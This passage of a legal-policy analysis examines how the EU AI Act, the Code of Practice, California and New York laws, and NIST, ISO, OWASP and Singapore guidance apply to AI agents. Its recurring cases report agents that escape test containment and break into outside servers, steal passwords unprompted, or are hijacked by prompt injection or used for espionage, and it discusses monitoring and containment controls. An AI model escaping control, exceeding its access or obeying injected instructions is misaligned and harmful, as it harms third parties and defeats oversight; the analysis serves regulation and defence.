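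Article 15 could be read to cover more than the items it lists, including an agent's uninstructed theft of passwords, but this reading is strained. A separate paragraph requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and a regulator might treat the theft as an error. However, engineers usually call a system robust if it keeps doing its job under difficult conditions, and an agent that steals a password to finish its task is doing that. Directed misuse is no easier to fit under Article 15, because a paying customer who gives an agent criminal instructions is not obviously an "unauthorised third party".

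The Omnibus does not close this gap, because it creates no duty to protect third parties from the agent. It leaves the text of Article 15 unchanged but, under certain conditions, treats a high-risk system as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements if the system meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This spares providers some duplicate paperwork.

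### Drift and substantial modification

All these duties depend on the provider knowing roughly how its system behaves. This is harder with agents because their behaviour can change after the provider has tested them. An agent may accumulate memories of earlier tasks, receive new tools or start using a newer version of its underlying model. Any of these may make it act differently, even if the rest of its software stays the same.

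A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

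If the recruitment agent's provider planned for it to learn that an employer prefers short summaries, that is a foreseen change. If the provider replaces the underlying model and had not planned to, that is plainly a change to the system, and a substantial one if it affects compliance. The case is harder if the agent finds, after months of use, that it can rank candidates faster by guessing the passwords to their private portfolios. Nobody decided on this change, and it may consist only of stored notes. The definition does not make clear whether a change in behaviour alone is "a change to an AI system".

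Nannini and colleagues treat this boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main compliance problems for agents. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements, and the Act's text supports this well. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies. A provider that cannot trace how its agent's behaviour has changed cannot meet either requirement or tell whether it needs a new assessment.

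The conclusion is compatible with their view that the Act covers agents in principle, since a law can cover a product by keeping it off the market. How many agents the conclusion would apply to depends largely on the word "untraceable". A provider can fix the version of the model, limit what the agent remembers and record every use of a tool. Nannini and colleagues also recommend enforcing access limits with ordinary software outside the model, which blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. They regard a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic task. An agent built this way may still behave unexpectedly, but its provider has a reasonable chance of detecting the behaviour.

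The Act can also be read more leniently. Its definition of an AI system expressly allows for systems that adapt after release, and Article 15 has specific rules for systems that continue to learn. Many of its requirements are matters of degree, such as an "appropriate" level of robustness. This wording strongly suggests that legislators did not want to require perfectly predictable systems. The strict conclusion is most convincing for agents with long memories and a wide choice of tools, and much less so for an agent that can only read CVs and fill in a form. Reassessment would not interrupt an attack in either case, because the provider has to discover the drift first.

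### When the duties start, and for whom

None of the six articles is binding yet. The Omnibus postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It mainly cites delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

Standards turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management. The standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity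 were still in development.

The standards may also be out of date when they are published. Nannini and colleagues found that the main recent catalogues of attacks on agents appeared after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents did not yet reflect them. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which warns that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

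In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) regards the demands on high-risk systems as excessive and complains that the Omnibus merely bought time. Someone worried about autonomous attacks could make the same complaint because they think the demands are too weak. The Omnibus does not directly amend Articles 9, 12, 14, 15 or 26, so the extra sixteen months for Annex III systems will not by themselves make the duties better suited to agents.

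Some systems will remain outside the rules even after the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for products already on the market. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system released before the cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is uncertain how this applies to an agent that receives small updates every week, since each update might be too minor to count as a significant change.

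Two exclusions are permanent. The first, for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, applies to private contractors as well as governments. If a firm sells the same agent to an army and to a bank, the Act still covers the sale to the bank. The second is for personal use. Private users are not deployers, so Article 26 does not require anyone to supervise a high-risk agent they use or keep its logs, though the provider's duties still apply.

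### The four cases

All four cases fall before December 2027, so the more useful question is how they would come out if the duties already applied.

In the Antigravity case, Google offered a programming environment, which is not an Annex III use. The agent would be high-risk only if Google's materials presented it as suitable for a much wider range of work without excluding Annex III uses. If it did qualify, the Act's requirements would suit the case fairly well. Google would have to protect the agent against manipulated inputs under Article 15, and the programmer's employer would have to monitor the agent and keep its logs. If the programmer were working on a personal project, only Google's duties would apply.

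Claude Code is also a programming tool, so the espionage case probably falls outside as well. Classifying it as high-risk would be of limited help, because Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for supervising the system and suspending its use if it endangers anyone's rights, and the deployer here was the group of spies. The spies might also claim the national-security exclusion, though EU lawmakers probably did not mean it to protect a foreign state spying on European organisations. Anthropic would keep its duties as provider because it sold the product commercially. It would have to consider foreseeable misuse under Article 9 and collect data on performance under Article 72, but neither article clearly requires the kind of detection system that discovered the campaign.

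The Hugging Face case is the furthest from the high-risk class, although the high-risk duties would have suited it best. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability, which is not a listed use. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It uses that term for a provider's trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An escape from an internal test hardly fits that description, although one could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet.

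But OpenAI was in effect both provider and deployer. It had the records, the technical knowledge and the ability to halt the agents. Under Article 26, it would have had to suspend the test as soon as it had reason to think the agents presented a risk. A regulator could have asked whether the alert of 27 June gave OpenAI that reason, and whether the on-call staff were right to let the run continue.

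In the open-weight case, the company released a model, and the criminal built the agent. The criminal may count as a provider for putting the system into service, but breaking into hospitals is not an Annex III use, so the agent is not high-risk. The hospital has no duties under the Act for an agent it neither supplied nor used. The only other party that could have duties is the company, and its duties do not depend on whether the agent is high-risk.

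## Duties on the makers of the most capable models

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, whatever their customers build with them. The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, and are already in force, unlike the rules for high-risk systems. A coding agent outside the high-risk class may therefore run on a model whose maker has to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

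### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk stems from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU and can spread at scale. Most models classed as posing systemic risk are included because of the amount of computation used to train them. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The maker must notify the European Commission, and can argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests.

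The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, and it says the model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". When deciding, it can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks, it says, include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on classification.

The size threshold is a crude way to identify the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code of Practice, includes a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider capabilities as well as computing power.

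Raising the threshold would focus the AI Office on the leading laboratories, but it could also exempt models that are good enough to attack a weak target. In the open-weight case, the agent only has to get past one hospital's defences. If the agent's model falls below the threshold and the Commission has not designated that model, its publisher has no systemic-risk duties.

### What Article 55 requires

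Article 55 gives the makers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

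None of the four duties expressly requires anyone to monitor an agent while it runs. The duty to mitigate is broad enough to include live monitoring, which is one way to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but a maker could argue that other safeguards are sufficient.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement began a year later, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the AI Office could enforce the duties. When enforcement started, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed risks to European cybersecurity and risks from "AI acting outside human control" among those the rules address.

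### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments. It applies to models rather than agents, but signatories must consider the software they can foresee others building the model into.

#### Risks and tests

Every signatory must assess four risks, even if it considers them unlikely: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers directed misuse such as the espionage case, and an uninstructed attack fits most naturally under loss of control. Hijacking fits less well. In the Antigravity case, the agent leaks one programmer's passwords, which is serious for the victim but hardly systemic unless the same trick works on very many users at once.

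The maker then has to evaluate the model for each risk, including through open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It also has to give the model realistic tools and scaffolding. This requirement is one of the Code's better features for agents, because a model that looks harmless in a chat window may be able to break into a network once it can run code.

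Signatories must "continuously" assess risk along the model's whole lifecycle. The Code breaks this duty down into lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", monitoring after release, and attention to serious incidents. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of training or a change in the model's "affordances", meaning the tools and access it has. Signatories must do a full assessment before release and after certain changes, including access to additional tools. A maker that gave its agent a new way to reach the internet might therefore have to assess it again, but would not have to watch what the agent did there.

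The Code may even encourage the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI. Signatories must report the model's risk both with its safeguards in place and when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out everything it can do. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for much the same reason. The Code's evaluation measures cover the quality of such tests in much more detail than their supervision.

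#### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 is the strongest in the chapter. Signatories may go on developing, offering or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, signatories must take steps to address them before proceeding. These can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

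The maker sets its own criteria but must justify them to the AI Office. For the four named risks, the maker must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI resumed the tests only three days after finding that agents had seized its software store. If the measure applied, OpenAI would have needed good grounds for considering the risk of losing control acceptable before it restarted. The repairs might have been enough in theory, but the agents reached the internet again the next day, which suggests that the safety margin was too small.

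Measure 4.2 governs a decision about a model and sets no deadline in minutes or hours. A maker can satisfy it with a committee that meets when new evidence arrives. The measure would have been useful at OpenAI because the warning signs lasted for weeks, but it would do little against an agent that misbehaved for the first time overnight and finished within five hours.

#### Safeguards

Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives eight examples, including "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" and tools for monitoring incidents among AI agents. A company that monitored and filtered inputs and outputs in real time could notice an agent scanning a stranger's network and cut it off. However, these are only examples, and a maker could instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests or limit access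 to vetted users.

One can reasonably argue that live monitoring is compulsory anyway. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, and signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose. In September 2025, Anthropic's systems detected the espionage campaign from its pattern of activity. If the other leading makers all monitor their hosted models, a maker that does not will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are appropriate. The argument is weaker for agents inside a laboratory, where practices vary more and outsiders know less about them. It also does not establish how quickly a maker must act. Anthropic took ten days to investigate and ban accounts.

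#### Security of the weights

Commitment 6 requires makers to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. This duty is continuous until the maker publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Makers must defend against insiders as well as outside thieves, and the tools for doing so, such as isolated environments and intrusion alarms, can also help contain an agent.

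The commitment is meant to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, not to protect third parties. An agent that leaves its weights where they are and attacks another company through an ordinary internet connection may not breach it. The seizure of OpenAI's software store is closer to a breach, because an intruder with administrator access may be able to go on to reach the weights. Models weaker than the best freely downloadable one are exempt, which makes sense for theft because a thief could download a better model for free.

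#### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires makers to carry out "post-market monitoring", a term the Act also uses for high-risk systems. They gather information to decide whether the risks are still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs an update. The suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws), privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Most of these would reveal an attack only afterwards.

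One sentence goes further and says that if signatories provide or deploy AI systems that integrate their own model, their monitoring must "include monitoring the model as part of these AI systems". This applies to Claude Code, which Anthropic built and ran on its own model. Google is in a similar position with Antigravity when the agent uses a Google model. However, the measure does not require live monitoring, or require anyone to intervene when the monitoring reveals something, so a monthly analysis of the logs might be enough.

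Makers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their overall safety framework at least once a year. Serious incidents and near misses can lead to an earlier update or review, but the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for updating a report. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities are shorter, from two to fifteen days.

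In the open-weight case, the maker has to do almost all of this before publishing the weights. It can test whether a criminal could remove the safeguards, and the Code suggests not publishing the weights at first as one possible precaution. After publication, the maker can search malware collections for signs of misuse, but it cannot see or halt the agent at the hospital, and recalling the model would not remove the criminal's copy.

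### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

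Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also absent from the list of signatories, but this does not show that they refused to sign.

Article 55 applies to a company with a systemic-risk model even if the company refuses to sign the Code. A non-signatory must still evaluate its model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, and it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. But it has not committed to the Code's more detailed measures, such as reporting every six months or monitoring the model inside its own products. The AI Office will probably use the Code as a yardstick anyway, since it has no other text as specific.

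Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, mentions that Meta's model Muse Spark also broke into outside systems during an evaluation. The difference may soon matter in that case, because the AI Office would have to argue directly from the general wording of Article 55.

### Models still under test

The duties may not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing the models internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the duties begin only when a model reaches the market, they may not have covered that model.

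#### The case for exclusion

This reading is based on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release, and on the matching exclusion in its definition of a general-purpose model, both described earlier.

Huxiu bases the argument on the Act's definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Article 55 applies only to providers, so it does not cover a company that has not yet done this. On this view, the gap exists because the law was designed for finished models, and the Code cannot fill it because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

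The exception for testing in real-world conditions fits an escape as badly for the most capable models as it does for high-risk systems. MLex (2026) also finds it unclear how the provision applies once a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

#### The case for coverage

The opposing reading, based on the wording of the duties, is that events before release can also count. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Code commits signatories to measures along the entire lifecycle, "including during development that occurs before and after" release. These words would have little effect if only events after release counted.

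A recital of the Act exempts a company's own models when they are used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal use can be covered. Andrš similarly concludes that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. Testing is arguably essential to a product that the company means to sell, and a break-in that exposes personal data affects people's rights. However, a recital guides interpretation and cannot override the Act's definitions.

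Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The exclusion's purpose supports his argument, since it exists to leave researchers free to experiment, and that freedom does not include breaking into another company's servers. But under its wording, whether the exclusion applies depends on what the company is using the model for, and OpenAI was using it for a test throughout.

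A compromise is possible for models being prepared for release. Their makers have to complete a full risk assessment before release, so they would have to account for events during testing by then at the latest. If a model escaped in July and was released in September, its assessment would have to include the escape. This would cover GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was preparing to release it, but not a research prototype that the company never meant to sell.

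#### What the Commission has said

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption is as broad as some suggest.

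The answer is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position, reported by Soares, that duties begin when a model's main training starts. If that is right, the Commission should not need to show that a test amounted to placing the model on the market. Under the Commission's position, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk and decide whether to proceed, but Measure 3.5 would not yet have applied, because it starts after market placement. If the internal test itself counted as market placement, OpenAI would also have had to monitor the model within the systems it deployed. This second interpretation fits the Act's text less well, but it would make it more likely that someone monitored the agents.

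So far the AI Office is acting as though it has authority. It has sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Constantin reports that the requests cover external evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged those documents insufficient. The investigation, first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), could produce the first official answer on internal testing. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how well people can monitor models.

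OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that the Act required a report, since a company may inform a regulator out of caution.

### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

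American state laws address internal use more explicitly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later retraining, according to Huxiu. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The framework must describe how the developer assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A laboratory in OpenAI's position could not avoid these duties by saying that its model was only a prototype.

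The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That harm can come from a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading its developer's control. Nothing published about the Hugging Face break-in suggests harm on that scale. The espionage case might also fail the oversight condition, because people approved several critical steps in each campaign.

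New York's RAISE Act follows California's model closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to watch its agents as they run. Huxiu reports that Illinois lists development among the activities it regulates, but that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment. According to Huxiu, the laws control training and testing only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

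But California's law can turn a voluntary promise into a duty. If a developer's framework commits it to monitoring all internal agents and halting those that leave their test environment, the developer must do both, or the state can seek penalties. A developer that makes only vague commitments takes on much less, so the law may give developers more reason to draft their frameworks cautiously than to run their agents cautiously.

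## What NIST and other voluntary standards say about agents in operation

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. In the United States, many of those standards come from NIST, whose AI documents are not legally binding by themselves. But any organisation can adopt them, including the travel agencies and hospitals that frontier-AI laws do not cover.

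### The four functions

NIST published its general framework for managing AI risks, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong, and makes a first decision about whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring. "Manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found, including how it responds to incidents.

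Each function consists of subcategories, which are short statements of results to achieve. NIST stresses that they are not a checklist and lets users choose among them. A company can therefore adopt only a few and truthfully report that it uses the framework.

Several subcategories apply to a running agent. Under Measure 2.4, the behaviour of a system and its components should be "monitored when in production". Under Measure 2.6, the system should be able to "fail safely", and its safety metrics should reflect "real-time monitoring, and response times for AI system failures". Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Manage 4.1 adds plans for override, incident response and recovery, and under Manage 4.3 organisations should communicate incidents to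 affected communities.

A booking agent that copies a stranger's database is acting outside its intended use, so a company that follows Manage 2.4 must have a way to turn it off. But NIST does not specify how quickly the company should do so, or what evidence should trigger the decision. Organisations also set their own tolerance for risk, and Manage 1.3 lists "accepting" among the possible responses even to high-priority risks. A company could identify hijacking as a serious danger, document it, accept it, and still be following the framework.

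A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or industry. NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, is somewhat more concrete about switching systems off. It recommends that organisations set "specific criteria that warrants the deactivation of GAI systems" (generative AI systems) and procedures for escalating incidents that meet them. It also covers hijacking through hidden instructions, which it calls indirect prompt injection.

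When a company writes criteria in advance, the person on duty does not have to make a difficult judgement. A written rule might have given OpenAI's on-call staff a reason to stop the test run after the 27 June alert, if it had described the kind of activity they were looking at.

### What is missing for agents

These two documents cover agents, because NIST's definition of an AI system, like the AI Act's, is broad enough to include them. Critics often say that the documents do not address agents, which is wrong about their scope but fairer as a complaint about their lack of detail.

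| What matters with an agent | What the framework's general wording covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) | Credentials that show which agent took an action, and on whose behalf |
| Permissions | A defined scope of application (Map 3.3) and an evaluation of security (Measure 2.7) | Limits on the files, accounts and networks an agent can reach |
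| Tool calls | Monitoring of the system and its components (Measure 2.4) | A check on each action before the agent takes it |
| Chains of agents | Monitoring of risks from third-party resources (Manage 3.1) | Rules for agents that instruct one another or pass on access |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. A competent security engineer evaluating an agent's "security and resilience" will ask which files it can open. NIST's older cybersecurity guidance also recommends giving every user and program only the access it needs.

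Identity is harder. If a company's agents all work through their users' accounts, the company may see that an account is reading the customer database but not whether an employee or an agent is using the account. It then cannot shut off a misbehaving agent without also locking out the employee. An identity system would help a victim less than it would help the company running the agents. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were on its servers, and an agent that breaks in with stolen passwords is unlikely to present its own credentials.

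A company in OpenAI's position could also argue that Measure 2.4 did not apply to its agents, because they were in a test and not in "production". The argument is weak, because NIST intends risk management to continue throughout a system's life, but the framework was written mainly with finished systems in mind.

### NIST's work on agents in 2026

In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure agents. Comments were due by 9 March, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards. Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, summarised the responses. It found that commenters rejected "the model will refuse" as a security control because attackers defeat models' defences so often. A large group, including the identity company Okta and the network company Cloudflare, wanted each agent to have its own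 verifiable credentials and limited authority. They also wanted "machine-speed revocation", so that a company could withdraw an agent's access as fast as the agent acts. Commenters agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

Revoking an agent's credentials in this way would be a true runtime control, because the agent could no longer open the database even if it kept producing plans. Revocation would not help against an agent that has already stolen someone else's password.

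In February NIST launched a programme to develop standards for AI agents. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols that agents can use to communicate, and research into agent authentication and identity. The programme aims to promote the adoption of agents as well as their security, and the document also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

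The same month, NIST published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. NIST proposed a demonstration project in which it would work with companies to apply existing identity standards to agents. It asked how an organisation should identify an agent, decide what it may do, and keep a record that links its actions to a responsible person. The paper was a set of questions for a future project, so it contained nothing to comply with. NIST staff returned to the subject in a series of blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared in August, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

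#### The unfinished control overlays

NIST's control overlays may eventually matter more. SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, includes specific measures for managing accounts, restricting access and recording events. An overlay selects the controls relevant to one kind of system and explains how to apply them. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". An "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is therefore an AI agent.

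NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, puts the overlay for agents last, after four other volumes, and schedules the final versions for 2027. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two volumes by mid-2026. In early December the project page still had only the January outline, which concerns predictive AI, the kind that forecasts or classifies.

Other 2026 drafts deal mostly with what happens before release. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) covers templates for describing AI systems to the public, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers a method for designing tests. An April concept note proposes a profile of the risk framework for operators of critical infrastructure.

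### The October guidance on escaped agents

On 16 October, after the summer's break-ins, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly issued voluntary guidance on running agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that use such agents.

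The document fills most of the gaps in the 2023 framework. It recommends restricting each agent's access to what its task requires, limiting communication between agents, and allowing network connections only to approved destinations where possible. Any necessary traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. Organisations should have a policy for responding to defined scenarios, with "infrastructure for automated enforcement" and mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". Automated enforcement matters because software can block an action between an agent's steps, which is too little time for a person to intervene. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them.

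Many of the practices correspond to something that went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies recommend mapping and restricting channels like the software store where OpenAI's agents left notes. The seventh practice in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming, which OpenAI's repairs in July did not achieve. The agencies also want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance also recommends a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, though a victim first has to know whom to contact.

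The agencies caution against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI, which may be the hardest advice to follow. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Adding human reviewers would not remove that problem. Fixed limits on access and network traffic are a better supplement, because they do not depend on a person or machine recognising an attack.

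#### Hijacking is left outside

The guidance applies to "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or controls. NIST, NSA and CISA define "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, an agent's action counts as instructed if it responds to a malicious prompt injection, and is then not treated as the primary cause of a control incident.

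The Hugging Face case fits this definition well, but the Antigravity and espionage cases do not. In the Antigravity case, an attacker wrote the instructions that the agent followed. The definition makes sense if the aim is to study why agents misbehave on their own, but it is hard to apply during an attack, when the company may not yet know which kind it faces. The agencies' technical controls would also help against hijacked agents, so a sensible company would use them before classifying the incident.

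Nobody in the open-weight case would use the guidance, because the publisher is not running the agent and a criminal running it has no interest in containing it.

### ISO, OWASP and Singapore

Three other voluntary documents are often mentioned alongside NIST's. They differ most in whether they specify a control that acts while an agent runs.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to supervise its AI. Its controls include monitoring systems in operation and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use. An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. The standard does not specify a mechanism that blocks an agent's next action, and a company could meet its requirements by recording everything and reviewing the records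 later.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and "rogue agents". Its recommendations include human approval for high-impact actions, software that checks tool calls before the agent can carry them out, and quick ways to disable an agent or revoke its credentials. Engineers can implement these runtime controls directly, but the list is advice, and OWASP does not certify that anyone has followed it.

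Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, to require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and to monitor agents continuously after release. It suggests that a serious alert may justify halting an agent until a person has reviewed it. It leaves companies to decide which actions are significant and which alerts are serious.

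| Document | Control that acts while an agent runs | Can an outside auditor certify compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Monitoring and a means of deactivation, without a required speed or trigger | No |
| October 2026 key practices | Access limits, network gateway, automated enforcement and termination | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Monitoring and logs, but no specified way to block or halt an agent | Yes |
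| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Checks on tool calls, human approval, disabling and revocation | No |
| Singapore's framework | Approval points, continuous monitoring and halting after serious alerts | No |

A company that wants a certificate to show customers will therefore choose ISO/IEC 42001, the one document in the table that does not specify how to stop an agent. The certificate is useful evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities and reviews its systems. Customers will have to ask separately whether an agent can send files to an unknown recipient outside working hours.

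### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A voluntary standard usually becomes binding through a contract. For example, a bank that buys an agent can require the seller to follow NIST's framework. The framework sets no response time, so the bank gains little from a contract that only names it. The bank would do better to specify which actions the agent must never take and how soon the seller must shut it down. Normally only the bank and the seller can enforce these terms, so the owner of a server that the agent attacks cannot rely on them.

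A public statement can have a similar effect. If a company advertises that it follows NIST's framework but does not, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the advertisement as deceptive. A company that never mentions the framework does not face this risk.

Federal law requires agencies to use NIST's security controls, including SP 800-53, for most of their information systems, and agencies pass many of these requirements on to contractors. If NIST finishes the overlay for agents, agencies will have a ready-made set of controls to require of suppliers. The risk framework is not mandatory in this way, so an agency that wanted suppliers to follow it would have to write it into each contract.

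Some US states give companies that follow a standard a defence in court, known as a safe harbour. Ohio's 2018 law protects a business against certain claims over data breaches if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53 but not its AI framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile and discovers through its own internal review that it has broken the law. The Texas law mainly bans certain deliberate uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, so the defence does not help a company whose agent breaks into a server by accident. NIST's documents are not among the harmonised standards that give a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act.

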